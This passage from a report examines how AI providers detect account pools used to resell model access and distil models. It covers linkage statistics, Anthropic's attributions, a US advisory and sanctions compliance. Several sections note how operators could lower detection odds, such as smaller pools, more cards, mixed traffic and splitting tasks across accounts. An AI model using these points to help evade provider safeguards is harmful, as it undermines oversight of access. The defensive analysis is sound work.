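Operators save effort by reusing cards, servers, devices and sign-up scripts, so the accounts in a pool tend to share some of these. The payments company Stripe offers businesses separate warnings for one person registering many accounts and for one account with many users, according to its *Multi-account and account sharing abuse evaluation (v2)*. A relay's pool should trigger both. Stripe can make these checks at registration and login, before the customer has paid anything.

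Verisoul, which sells fraud detection, gives each pair of accounts a link score from 0 to 1. Two accounts used in the same browser get a score of 1, and a shared device gives a lower score. Verisoul also compares email addresses after removing dots and plus signs, which catches people who register slight variations of one address.

Sign-up times can also link accounts. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, tested a similar method on domains that appeared on abuse blocklists during one week in September 2025. Its researchers looked for other domains with the same registrar and nameservers, created within seconds or hours of the reported one, and then compared the names. They found at least one associated domain for 56.4 per cent of the reported domains, according to *ICANN* (2026), a summary by the registrar OSIR. OSIR warns that ordinary automation produces very similar signals.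 An IT department that opens 50 staff accounts in one morning would match this pattern.

Accounts in one network may also be active at the same times. Suppose two unrelated accounts each start 50 sessions at random times in a week, which has 10,080 minutes. On average, they will start a session in the same minute 50 × 50 / 10,080 times, or about 0.25. About two pairs in ten trillion would match ten or more times by chance. But ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, so about ten pairs would do so. Scheduled jobs are a more common cause of false links. If two unrelated companies both run a script at the start of every hour, their accounts will match 168 times a week.

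Relays that switch accounts mid-conversation leave a stronger link, because they resend through the new account, word for word, a history that the provider has already processed under the old one. A provider could compute a short digest of each conversation's opening and look for the same digest under different accounts. The digest has to cover the user's own words, because everyone who uses a given coding tool sends the same standard instructions. Even then, a company gateway that spreads conversations across the company's own accounts would also produce matches.

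Prompts can be similar without being identical, particularly when a program fills in a template. Similarity can be measured by cutting each prompt into overlapping runs of five words, then dividing the number of runs that two prompts share by the total number of distinct runs in the two. A 50-word prompt has 46 runs. If two such prompts differ by one word in the middle, they share 41 runs out of 51, a similarity of 80 per cent. Unrelated prompts score close to zero. People also copy popular prompts from websites, so the number of accounts and the volume matter as much as the similarity. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is harmless by itself, but Anthropic treats it as evidence when variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

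### Combining the evidence

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, set out the standard way to combine such evidence in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Their problem was to decide whether two records in different files described the same person. Here the question is whether the same reseller runs two accounts. Call such a pair linked. For each trait, let *m* be the share of linked pairs that have it in common and *u* the share of unlinked pairs that do. Each shared trait then multiplies the odds that a pair is linked:

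odds after = odds before × (m₁ / u₁) × (m₂ / u₂) × …

Suppose the odds that a random pair of accounts is linked are one in a million, which would be about right if a provider had ten million accounts and one network held 10,000 of them. Suppose also that 30 per cent of linked pairs share a payment card, against one in a million unlinked pairs, and that half of linked pairs share a hosting address, against 1 per cent of unlinked pairs. These numbers are illustrative.

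odds with a shared card = 0.000001 × (0.3 / 0.000001) = 0.3

odds with a shared address as well = 0.3 × (0.5 / 0.01) = 15

Odds of 0.3 mean that the pair is probably not linked, even though the two accounts share a card. Odds of 15 to 1 are a probability of about 94 per cent. Counting the pairs gives the same result:

| Pairs of accounts | Linked | Unlinked | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 50 million | 50 trillion | 0.000001 |
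| Pairs that share a card | 15 million | 50 million | 0.3 |
| Pairs that share a card and a hosting address | 7.5 million | 500,000 | 15 |

A trait that two accounts do not share multiplies the odds that they belong to one network by (1 − m) / (1 − u). This factor is about 0.7 for the card, so having different cards lowers the odds only slightly. That is reasonable, since a pool normally uses many cards.

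Fellegi and Sunter's method uses two thresholds. It links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Setting the thresholds well requires good estimates of *m* and *u*. A provider can estimate *u* from random pairs of accounts, since nearly all of them are unlinked. It can estimate *m* from test purchases, because accounts that serve the same relay are known to belong together. Relays that are easy to buy from may be less careful than others to hide the links between their accounts, in which case the estimate of *m* will be too high.

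The odds also depend on pool size. If the same 10,000 accounts belonged to 50 separate pools of 200, only about a million pairs would be linked instead of 50 million, and a shared card and address would give odds of 0.3 instead of 15. Spreading accounts over more cards also lowers the odds. If each card in the network of 10,000 paid for only 20 accounts, two random members would share a card with a probability of about 0.002, and the final odds would be about 0.1.

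### Traits that travel together

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the traits are independent among linked pairs and among unlinked ones. Cards and billing addresses are not independent, because two accounts with the same card almost always have the same billing address. Suppose 30 per cent of linked pairs share a billing address, against one in 10,000 unlinked pairs. After a card match, the formula would multiply the odds by another 3,000, from 15 to 45,000, even though the address match adds almost no evidence.

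The example's odds may be too high if the unlinked accounts belong to coworkers. A hundred companies that each pay for 1,000 staff accounts with one card would produce all 50 million unlinked pairs that share a card. Staff of the same company also tend to connect through the same gateway. If half of these pairs share a hosting address, 25 million unlinked pairs share both traits, not 500,000. The odds are then 7.5 / 25, or 0.3, the same as with the card alone.

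The provider can avoid this mistake by counting how often ordinary customers share the whole combination, rather than multiplying the frequencies of its parts. It can also set aside companies it has already checked.

Some values of a trait are much more common than others. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, measured traffic to a global content delivery network and found that 5 per cent of client addresses accounted for more than half of all web requests. Sharing one of those addresses is weak evidence that accounts are linked, while sharing a server that only three accounts have ever used is strong evidence. The provider should therefore calculate *u* separately for each address. Blank fields and default values need the same care, because thousands of unrelated accounts can have them in common.

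### From pairs to clusters

To find a whole network, a provider can draw each account as a point and each link as a line between two points. The simplest rule puts all accounts connected by a chain of lines into one cluster, so one bad link can join an innocent customer to a pool. For example, a student might buy a login from a reseller and use it on a laptop where she also uses her own paid account. The laptop connects her account to the pool, and her home address may connect her flatmates' accounts to hers.

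Long chains are unreliable even when each link is likely to be correct. If each link has odds of 15 to 1 and the links are independent, the probability that all ten links in a chain are correct is 0.9375^10, or about 52 per cent.

When there are many accounts, even a small error rate can also merge most of them into one cluster. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed around 1960 that when random links average more than one per point, a single giant cluster forms. At two per point, it contains about 80 per cent of all points. With ten million accounts, a rule that wrongly links one in five million unrelated pairs creates an average of two false links per account. Real errors are concentrated among accounts that share offices or cards, so the merged clusters would be patchier than in this model.

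The 15-to-1 odds in the earlier example are a poor guide to how many customers are at risk. If the 500,000 wrong links were scattered at random, they would involve about 950,000 innocent accounts, nearly a hundred times the number in the network. But an innocent account would usually have one link, while each member of the network would have about 1,500. A provider can use this difference by requiring that an account be linked to many members of a cluster, and by splitting clusters where only one or two links connect the parts.

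Requiring many links protects the student but not a company, whose staff accounts also form a dense cluster. Linking can show that one party controls a group of accounts, but the provider needs other evidence, such as a marker from a test purchase, to show that this party is reselling.

### Anthropic's report on three laboratories

In the best-known case of large-scale account linking, Anthropic attributed the 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier to distillation campaigns by three laboratories. According to its report of 23 February 2026, MiniMax obtained most of the more than 16 million exchanges.

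| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic | Evidence specific to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, identical patterns, synchronised traffic; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
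| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic said it also compared network addresses and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

Linking accounts to a company takes evidence that they worked together and evidence of who ran them. Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic suggest that the accounts attributed to DeepSeek worked together, but these patterns would look the same if an unrelated reseller ran the accounts. The request metadata connects the accounts to DeepSeek, though Anthropic did not say what it contained. A researcher's name in the metadata would show that the researcher used Claude, but not what the laboratory did with the answers.

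The content of the prompts helps answer that question. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is useful as training data but an unusual request for a customer to make thousands of times. The volume alone would not have been persuasive, because a company that ran a 5,000-question test 30 times would also generate 150,000 exchanges.

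Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary developers also try new models quickly, so the switch would be stronger evidence that the accounts were linked if the same templates moved to the new model. Anthropic did not say whether they did.

One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In a hypothetical case where each of 20,000 accounts sent 600 requests and a tenth were for distillation, each account would have only 60 distillation requests among 540 ordinary ones, but the network would have 1.2 million. Mixing therefore hides distillation much better from checks on single accounts than from checks on the whole network.

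Mixing also makes the total of 24,000 accounts a poor guide to the amount of distillation. Anthropic did not say whether the 20,000 accounts were among them. If they were, most of the accounts it attributed to the three laboratories also served other people. The number of exchanges per account varied too. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or more than 3,400 each, about five times the average across the three campaigns.

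Anthropic responded by building classifiers for prompts that try to extract reasoning and tools to detect coordinated activity across accounts. It also began sharing technical indicators with other companies and tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people most often used to open fraudulent accounts.

### The allegation against Alibaba

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that the letter accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses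 Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the requests concentrated on software engineering and agents' reasoning. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

These figures come to 640,000 exchanges a day, or only about 26 per account. One programmer with a coding agent can send more than that in an hour. A limit on each account's volume would have missed the campaign, so Anthropic must have relied on what the accounts had in common.

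### The White House memo and the joint advisory

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo, NSTM-4, about the issue. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, but he named no companies (Defense One, 2026). The administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) compared these promises to the government's ineffective measures against earlier thefts of intellectual property. The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill to list and sanction those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*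 (2026).

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). WaterISAC (2026), which passes security warnings to water utilities, lists it as AA26-251A. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They describe requests sent through the providers' own APIs, cloud companies, aggregators that remove identifying details, and transfer stations, with automatic switching when a provider blocks one route.

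SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies described linked accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. StepFun allegedly pooled its employees' accounts and spread sessions among them. A company can therefore run a pool without buying from a relay.

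The agencies make three recommendations:

- **Detection.** Providers should watch for subscribers who use far more than they pay for, new accounts that reach their limit immediately, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. A developer who buys a plan to run agents overnight may match the first two.
- **Altered responses.** Providers should subtly change their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less valuable.
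- **Shared intelligence.** AI companies, cloud platforms and aggregators should compare activity, since each sees only part of a campaign.

The agencies advise against telling suspected distillers about altered responses, but they want researchers to be told. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that every false positive would be an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know. The risk is greater when the provider alters responses for a whole cluster of accounts, because one wrong link can include a customer whose own requests look normal.

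The advisory is much more detailed than the memo, but some of its details conflict. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, too late to help train the first version of R1, released in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so not every entry implies illicit access.

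The agencies say Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve software engineering and customer-service dialogue. This supports Anthropic's accusation but does not confirm the spring 2026 campaign. SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the agencies' allegations as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI, according to The Next Web. The embassy had already called the White House's accusations "pure slander".

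### Ordinary customers in the same network

In May 2026, before the letter about Alibaba and the advisory, Qian replied to the memo and to Anthropic's February report. She argues that both documents treat proxies as something a few laboratories designed for distillation, when the laboratories are a handful of customers in a much larger market of ordinary users. On this view, a network of 20,000 accounts exists because many people want cheap access to Claude, and it would still exist if every laboratory stopped using it.

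Anthropic's evidence partly supports Qian, since the company found distillation mixed with unrelated customers' requests. It also wrote that the laboratories used commercial proxy services, which implies that the services have other business. Her objection applies less to the agencies' advisory than to the memo, because the advisory describes transfer stations as a grey market that the companies use. But Qian relied on desk research and informal conversations, and she gives no figure for the share of relay traffic that comes from ordinary users. Anthropic has the data to estimate that share but did not include an estimate in the February report.

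Her argument matters for enforcement because closing a network cuts off everyone in it. If she is right, linking accounts can also do less against distillation. Qian notes that collections of Claude's reasoning, with no clear source, circulate openly on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In September, Anthropic claimed that SenseTime had bought stored conversations from data vendors, which would be a similar route. A laboratory that buys conversations from relays need not send templated prompts itself, so a search for coordinated prompts would lead only to the ordinary customers who wrote those conversations.

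Qian is also sceptical about Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across conversations. Clio once identified a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, and Anthropic banned them. She expects it to do much worse when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and sends them through different accounts, because the steps may not look alike.

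Outsiders cannot check how accurately Anthropic linked the accounts. The February report does not define a fraudulent account, state the period in which the 16 million exchanges took place, or give an error rate. Readers can compare MiniMax's campaign with its public product plans, but they can't see the metadata that identified researchers and staff. The advisory is only partly independent confirmation because, according to SecureWorld, the agencies cite the industry's own disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic could let outside auditors test its method on accounts whose owners it already knows, including large companies with shared cards and gateways, without publishing the traits it uses to link accounts.

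## Checking customers, their owners and their customers

Linking accounts can show that one party controls 200 of them without showing who that party is. Banks have the same difficulty with shell companies, and governments have long required them to find out who owns or controls a customer. An AI provider can borrow many of the banks' methods and learn from their mistakes.

### How banks check their customers

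The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of sanctioned people and companies, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). US firms may not deal with anyone on the list and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to someone on it, which is why OFAC calls those listed "blocked persons". A bank checks new customers against the list and rechecks existing ones as the list changes.

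Screening software accepts near matches as well as exact ones because a name can have several spellings. One way to find near matches is to count how many letters have to change to turn one name into another. Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian businessman under US sanctions, is one letter away from Suleyman Kerimov, another spelling of his name, but also from Suleiman Karimov, who may be somebody else. Chinese names are harder still, because the Latin spelling drops the characters and tones, and many people are called Wang Wei. To tell a customer from a namesake, a bank needs a second detail such as a date of birth, which an AI provider may not have.

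There are few published error rates for name screening. OFAC's settlements describe particular misses but not how many names a firm screened correctly. A provider could measure its own miss rate by running altered spellings of listed names through its system and counting how many the system misses.

Screening also depends on the people who do it. Mr. Sanctions' *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015 for Apparent Violations* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog, describes a freight forwarder with about a dozen employees. From early 2023, the firm told its employees to compare the names, addresses, emails and phone numbers in each transaction with the SDN List. They still failed to recognise a sanctioned Chinese supplier and arranged a shipment for it.

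A blocked person can also own a company whose name isn't listed, so banks ask companies for their beneficial owners. A US rule that took effect in 2018 required banks to record everyone who owned 25 per cent or more of a company, plus one person who ran it. Once the account is open, the bank watches for activity that doesn't fit what the customer said about itself, such as a bakery that starts receiving large transfers from five countries. If the bank suspects a crime, it reports the customer to the Treasury's financial-crime unit and is not allowed to tell the customer.

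### What the law requires of an AI provider

Sanctions law also binds AI providers. In a settlement with the payment company BitPay, OFAC (2021) wrote that sanctions obligations "apply to all U.S. persons". One recent case involved IMG Academy, a Florida school and sports centre, which paid $1.72 million over tuition and other payments involving two sanctioned people, according to *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Hughes Hubbard. OFAC took 14 public enforcement actions in 2025, with a focus on "gatekeepers" outside banking, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

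JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* notes that civil liability is strict, so a firm can owe a penalty without knowing whom it was serving. Knowledge makes the penalty much larger. In June 2025 OFAC fined the venture capital firm GVA Capital almost $216 million for knowingly managing a sanctioned oligarch's investment through his nephew.

Most of the other checks come from the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The Act applies to financial institutions, not to companies that sell access to a model.

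| Check | US bank | US AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse blocked persons and sanctioned territories | Required | Required |
| Screen names against the SDN List | The practical way to comply | The same |
| Verify each customer's identity | Required | By choice |
| Record beneficial owners | Required for most companies | By choice, though a blocked owner can put a customer off limits |
| Monitor activity for suspected crime | Required | By choice |
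| Freeze and report blocked property | Required | Required |
| File suspicious-activity reports | Required | No such duty |

A provider could breach its duty to freeze property by refunding a blocked customer. If it finds that a blocked person holds an account with $500 of prepaid credit, its usual response might be to close the account and refund the money. Because the credit is blocked property, the provider would probably have to freeze it and report it to OFAC instead. Gracetown, a New York property manager, received payments from a sanctioned oligarch's company and failed to report blocked assets for more than 45 months, according to the December 2025 issue of Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap*. OFAC penalised it $7.1 million.

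Treasury sanctions cover very little of the relay trade. They bar most dealings with Iran, Cuba, North Korea and some Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, but not with an ordinary developer in Shanghai. A relay that gives users in Shanghai access to Claude therefore breaks Anthropic's contract, but that alone doesn't violate US sanctions. If the relay also has customers in Tehran, the provider may be breaking sanctions law without knowing it.

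### Rules for cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, proposed requiring US companies that rent out cloud computing, and their foreign resellers, to run customer identification programmes. Blank Rome, a law firm, compares these programmes to the know-your-customer records that banks keep. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

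The proposal defined cloud services broadly enough to include proxy services and content delivery networks, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. It might have helped with relays on rented American servers, such as the 304 that Team Cymru studied, because the hosting company would have had to identify any foreign customer renting one. But in March 2025 AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and no final version appears to have followed.

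On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a newer rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced computing equipment in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that wants to avoid needing a licence has to find out where its large customers' ultimate parents are headquartered. The rule is about computing power, so it applies more clearly to companies that rent out chips than to those that sell a model's answers by the token.

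No current US rule appears to require model providers in general to verify their customers' identities. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have required Anthropic to check nationality, but the government lifted it within three weeks.

### Who owns the customer

Under the Treasury's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if it is not on a list itself. Anthropic's similar rule of September 2025 sets the threshold at more than 50 per cent, so a 50-50 joint venture does not meet it. The rule counts owners that are companies in unsupported regions, wherever the customer operates, so Anthropic needs to know where an owner is based, not whether it is on a list.

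The Treasury rule counts the combined stake that blocked people hold in a company. If one owns 30 per cent and another owns 25 per cent, the total is 55 per cent and the company is blocked, though neither owns half.

The Treasury rule also works down a chain one company at a time. Suppose a blocked person owns 50 per cent of company A, and A owns 50 per cent of company B. The blocked person's stake makes A a blocked person too, and A owns half of B, so B is also blocked. Multiplying the stakes would give 25 per cent and wrongly suggest that B is not blocked.

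The table applies both methods to five invented structures. X is a blocked person in the Treasury column and a company based in Shanghai in the Anthropic column. Nobody else is blocked or Chinese unless noted.

| Who owns customer B | Multiplied stake | Blocked under the Treasury rule? | Over Anthropic's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 30% and a second such owner 25% | 55% | Yes | Yes, if stakes add up |
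| X owns 50% of A, which owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes | No |
| X owns 51% of A, which owns 51% of B | 26% | Yes | Only if counted step by step |
| X owns 49% of A, which owns all of B | 49% | No | No |
| X owns 45% of A and 10% of B; A owns the other 90% of B | 50.5% | No | Only if multiplied |

The third and fifth rows depend on how Anthropic counts indirect ownership, which the threshold alone does not settle. Anthropic's rule also covers any organisation whose owners put it under the control of an unsupported region, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today (2025). An equal joint venture run by its Chinese partner could fail this control test. The test is harder to evade than a percentage threshold, but honest customers may have more trouble applying it to themselves.

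Banks' forms can miss owners who matter. If three blocked people each own 20 per cent of a company, the company is blocked because together they own 60 per cent, but a form that covers only owners with 25 per cent or more would list none of them. An AI provider that copied the banks' form would have the same gap, so it should ask about smaller owners too, or at least for the total share held from unsupported regions.

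The US government has not settled how far export restrictions should follow ownership. In September 2025 BIS extended some of its restrictions to affiliates of companies on restricted-party lists, then suspended the change in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

### Owners who hide

Companies can respond to an ownership rule by changing what the paperwork shows. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) lists warning signs that a blocked person has given up property only on paper. They include:

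- a sale on terms that make no commercial sense;
- a transfer to a relative or close associate;
- a transfer shortly before or after sanctions take effect;
- a former owner who still helps to run the business;
- vague answers to questions about that person's role.

An AI provider could also look for these signs when enforcing an ownership rule. Suppose a Hangzhou company owned all of a Singapore firm, then sold 60 per cent to one of the firm's managers for a token price two weeks after Anthropic announced its rule. The firm would pass the percentage test, but the price, the date and the buyer would all justify more questions.

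The law firm Davis Polk objects mainly that the guidance blurs the 50 Percent Rule, which used to give firms a clear test based on ownership alone. The guidance appears to make control count as well. Davis Polk adds that many of the warning signs can be innocent. Wealthy people put assets in trust for relatives for reasons unrelated to sanctions, and owners who genuinely sell their stakes are likely to do so around the time sanctions are imposed. The guidance gives no example of how a firm can clear a customer who shows a warning sign. OFAC says that the guidance does not have the force of law and that no sign is decisive. An AI provider's customers would have the same complaint if the provider tested for control without publishing its criteria.

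Often the evidence is already in the provider's files. Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations* (2026) describes how Extreme Networks, a US networking company, sold equipment to MMZA, a Russian missile maker. At the time, MMZA was blocked only because of its majority owner. Extreme's Russian subsidiary named a different company as the end user on all nine orders, and the US compliance team screened and approved every order. Yet seven of the nine orders carried MMZA's email addresses or gave its Moscow office as the destination. When Extreme asked its distributor for the end user's website, the distributor twice sent MMZA's, then called this a mistake, and Extreme accepted the explanation. Including a parallel Justice Department settlement, the penalties totaled more than $2.5 million, according to Appel's *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss"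 non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations* (2026).

A provider could easily make the comparison that Extreme missed. If a customer declares itself an independent Singapore company but its staff sign in with email addresses from a group in Hangzhou, the mismatch needs explaining.

Ownership checks work best against the overseas arms of large Chinese groups and less well against resellers. A reseller's shell company in Malaysia may have a local owner only on paper. It may also actually belong to a Malaysian, in which case no ownership rule applies to it, however many customers it has in China.

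### Location data that firms held and did not use

OFAC has repeatedly penalised firms that could have worked out where their users were. BitPay accepted digital currency from shoppers and paid merchants in ordinary money. It screened the merchants but not the shoppers, although it sometimes received the shoppers' names, addresses and phone numbers and, from November 2017, their IP addresses. Shoppers in Iran, Cuba, North Korea and other sanctioned places made 2,102 purchases worth about $129,000. BitPay settled for $507,375.

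The exchange ShapeShift settled with OFAC for $750,000 after processing more than 17,000 transactions for users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria (Willkie, 2025). OFAC held that ShapeShift knew or should have known where these users were because it had their IP address data (DLA Piper, 2026).

Kraken, another digital currency exchange, checked customers' IP addresses only when they signed up. Between 2015 and 2019, customers who had opened accounts outside Iran made 826 trades from what appeared to be Iran. Kraken paid $362,158.70 and agreed to spend another $100,000 on compliance. OFAC (2022) warned that checking location only when an account is opened, and not "throughout the lifetime of the account", could expose a company to sanctions risk.

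A firm can make the opposite mistake and check only its newer customers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$7.6 million penalty shows sanctions dangers for emerging technology companies* describes a trading platform that introduced customer checks 16 months after opening. It did not apply them to existing customers, so people who had already said they lived in a sanctioned place could generally keep trading.

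The brokerage TradeStation had two layers of location checks and still missed 481 trades from Iran, Syria and Crimea, according to OFAC (2026). It failed in several ways at once:

1. In 2018 the company introduced software that ran its mobile app through a server in the United States. One layer of checks then read the server's address instead of the user's, so every mobile user appeared to be in the United States.
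2. In June 2021 an employee switched off the other layer for an update and forgot to switch it back on.
3. A service that sent a daily report of blocked attempts expired that September. For more than eight months nobody asked why the reports had stopped.
4. The company had a tool that imitated visits from sanctioned countries to test the system, but its internet and cloud suppliers blocked the test visits before they arrived.

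TradeStation earned less than $2,000 from the trades and paid $1,110,661, more than 550 times as much.

The first of these failures is a small-scale version of the relay problem, except that TradeStation owned the server and could have passed on the user's address. An AI provider can't make a relay do that, but it can make sure its own apps and cloud partners don't hide addresses in the same way. It can also run regular test visits from addresses in unsupported regions and treat a day with no refusals as a fault to investigate.

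OFAC's *Sanctions Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry* recommends management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training, with the details depending on each company's size, products and customers. OFAC cites the guidance in its Kraken and Exodus releases. The guidance does not address AI providers, but the two settlements are based on general law that applies to any US company with an online service, and they show what OFAC expects a company to do with location data.

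Those expectations go beyond IP addresses. OFAC told companies in BitPay's industry to screen "all available information", and in a later case it counted users' own statements about where they were. Chatbot users often mention where they live, but OFAC does not appear to have said whether a sentence in a prompt counts. Collecting less data to avoid holding evidence of what the provider knew would be a poor defence, because OFAC also faulted Kraken for being slow to introduce automatic IP blocking.

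### Identity documents and selfies

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking for a photo ID and a live selfie to compare with it, but only after certain kinds of use or when its systems flag an account. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI service to do this. Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesman quoted in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, described identity verification as one of several evolving detection systems.

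In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. Someone at the organisation had to present a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. To verify 200 organisations within 90 days, a reseller would need 200 people with eligible IDs.

Checks like these work best against bulk registration, because a merchant can get virtual cards and rented phone numbers for 1,000 accounts but can't supply a different face for each one. They also stop someone who has a stolen card but not the cardholder's documents. But resellers can recruit real people to pass the checks.

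Even then, the check raises the reseller's costs, and raises them more if the provider also closes accounts quickly. In the earlier invented example, a reseller made $100 a month by splitting one subscription. Suppose a verified account costs $50 more than an unverified one. If the account lasts a month, the reseller keeps half the profit. If the provider closes it after two weeks, the reseller needs two accounts a month and the profit is gone, even before counting the lost subscription fee.

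A passport shows citizenship, but Anthropic's normal rules depend on location and ownership, so a Chinese citizen living in Berlin is allowed to use Claude. An identity check also doesn't show who uses the account afterwards, because the person in the selfie may hand over the login the same day.

A provider that checks identity only at sign-up repeats Kraken's mistake, because it learns only who opened the account. It makes more sense to check again when the account's behaviour changes, since a genuine customer can take another selfie in a minute, while a pool operator has to find the original person. Selective checks still miss accounts that are never flagged. Qian, for example, says she still uses Claude from mainland China through a VPN without triggering the check. Checking everyone would close that gap, but it would burden millions of legitimate users and leave the provider holding far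 more identity documents, which are themselves a risk.

### Customers of customers

Much of a provider's traffic comes from people who are not its customers but use an app, an aggregator or a cloud company that has an account with it. Banks call the equivalent arrangement nesting. A small foreign bank that wants to make payments in dollars opens an account, known as a correspondent account, at a large American bank. If the small bank lets a third bank send payments through that account, the third bank's customers reach the American financial system through an American bank that has never dealt with them.

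US rules require banks to find out whether certain higher-risk foreign banks let other banks use their US accounts, and to identify those other banks. The US bank examines the foreign bank's ownership and controls but does not normally vet each of its customers. It also watches the payments, asks about suspicious ones, and can close the account if the answers are poor.

This is easier for banks than for AI providers because a payment message normally includes the names of the sender and the recipient. The American bank can therefore screen both against the SDN List even though it knows neither. A request to a model includes the intermediary's key and the text, but nothing that reliably identifies the person who wrote it.

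BitPay had this problem too. Dechert's *OFAC Action Against BitPay, Inc. Demonstrates Focus on Digital Currency Industry* calls the case notable because BitPay failed to screen "its customers' customers". BitPay held some of their details, so it could have screened them. Afterwards it blocked IP addresses from sanctioned countries, checked shoppers' addresses and email domains, and required a photo ID and a selfie for payments of $3,000 or more. An aggregator could similarly ask for documents only from users who spend above a threshold, which would leave small customers alone and still cover anyone running a large distillation campaign from a single account.

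What a provider can learn about the end user, and what it can ask for, depends on the channel:

| Channel | Who can see the end user | What a contract can require |
|---|---|---|
| App or chatbot built on the model | The app's developer | Country limits, a pseudonymous ID for each user, caps on each user's traffic |
| Aggregator | The aggregator, unless its customer is another middleman | The same, plus identity checks for heavy users and a duty to investigate flagged ones |
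| Cloud company | The cloud company sees its direct customer, who may serve others | Ownership checks, searches on request, closure of accounts that resell without permission |
| Company gateway | The employer | A named employee for each key or service account |
| Relay | The relay | Nothing, because the relay has hidden what it is |

Intermediaries can easily supply pseudonymous user IDs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs have both had an optional field in which an app can send a code for each user, such as a scrambled account number. The provider can then see, for example, that one key serves 10,000 users and that one of them sends half the traffic, without learning any names. It still has to trust the developer to assign the codes honestly.

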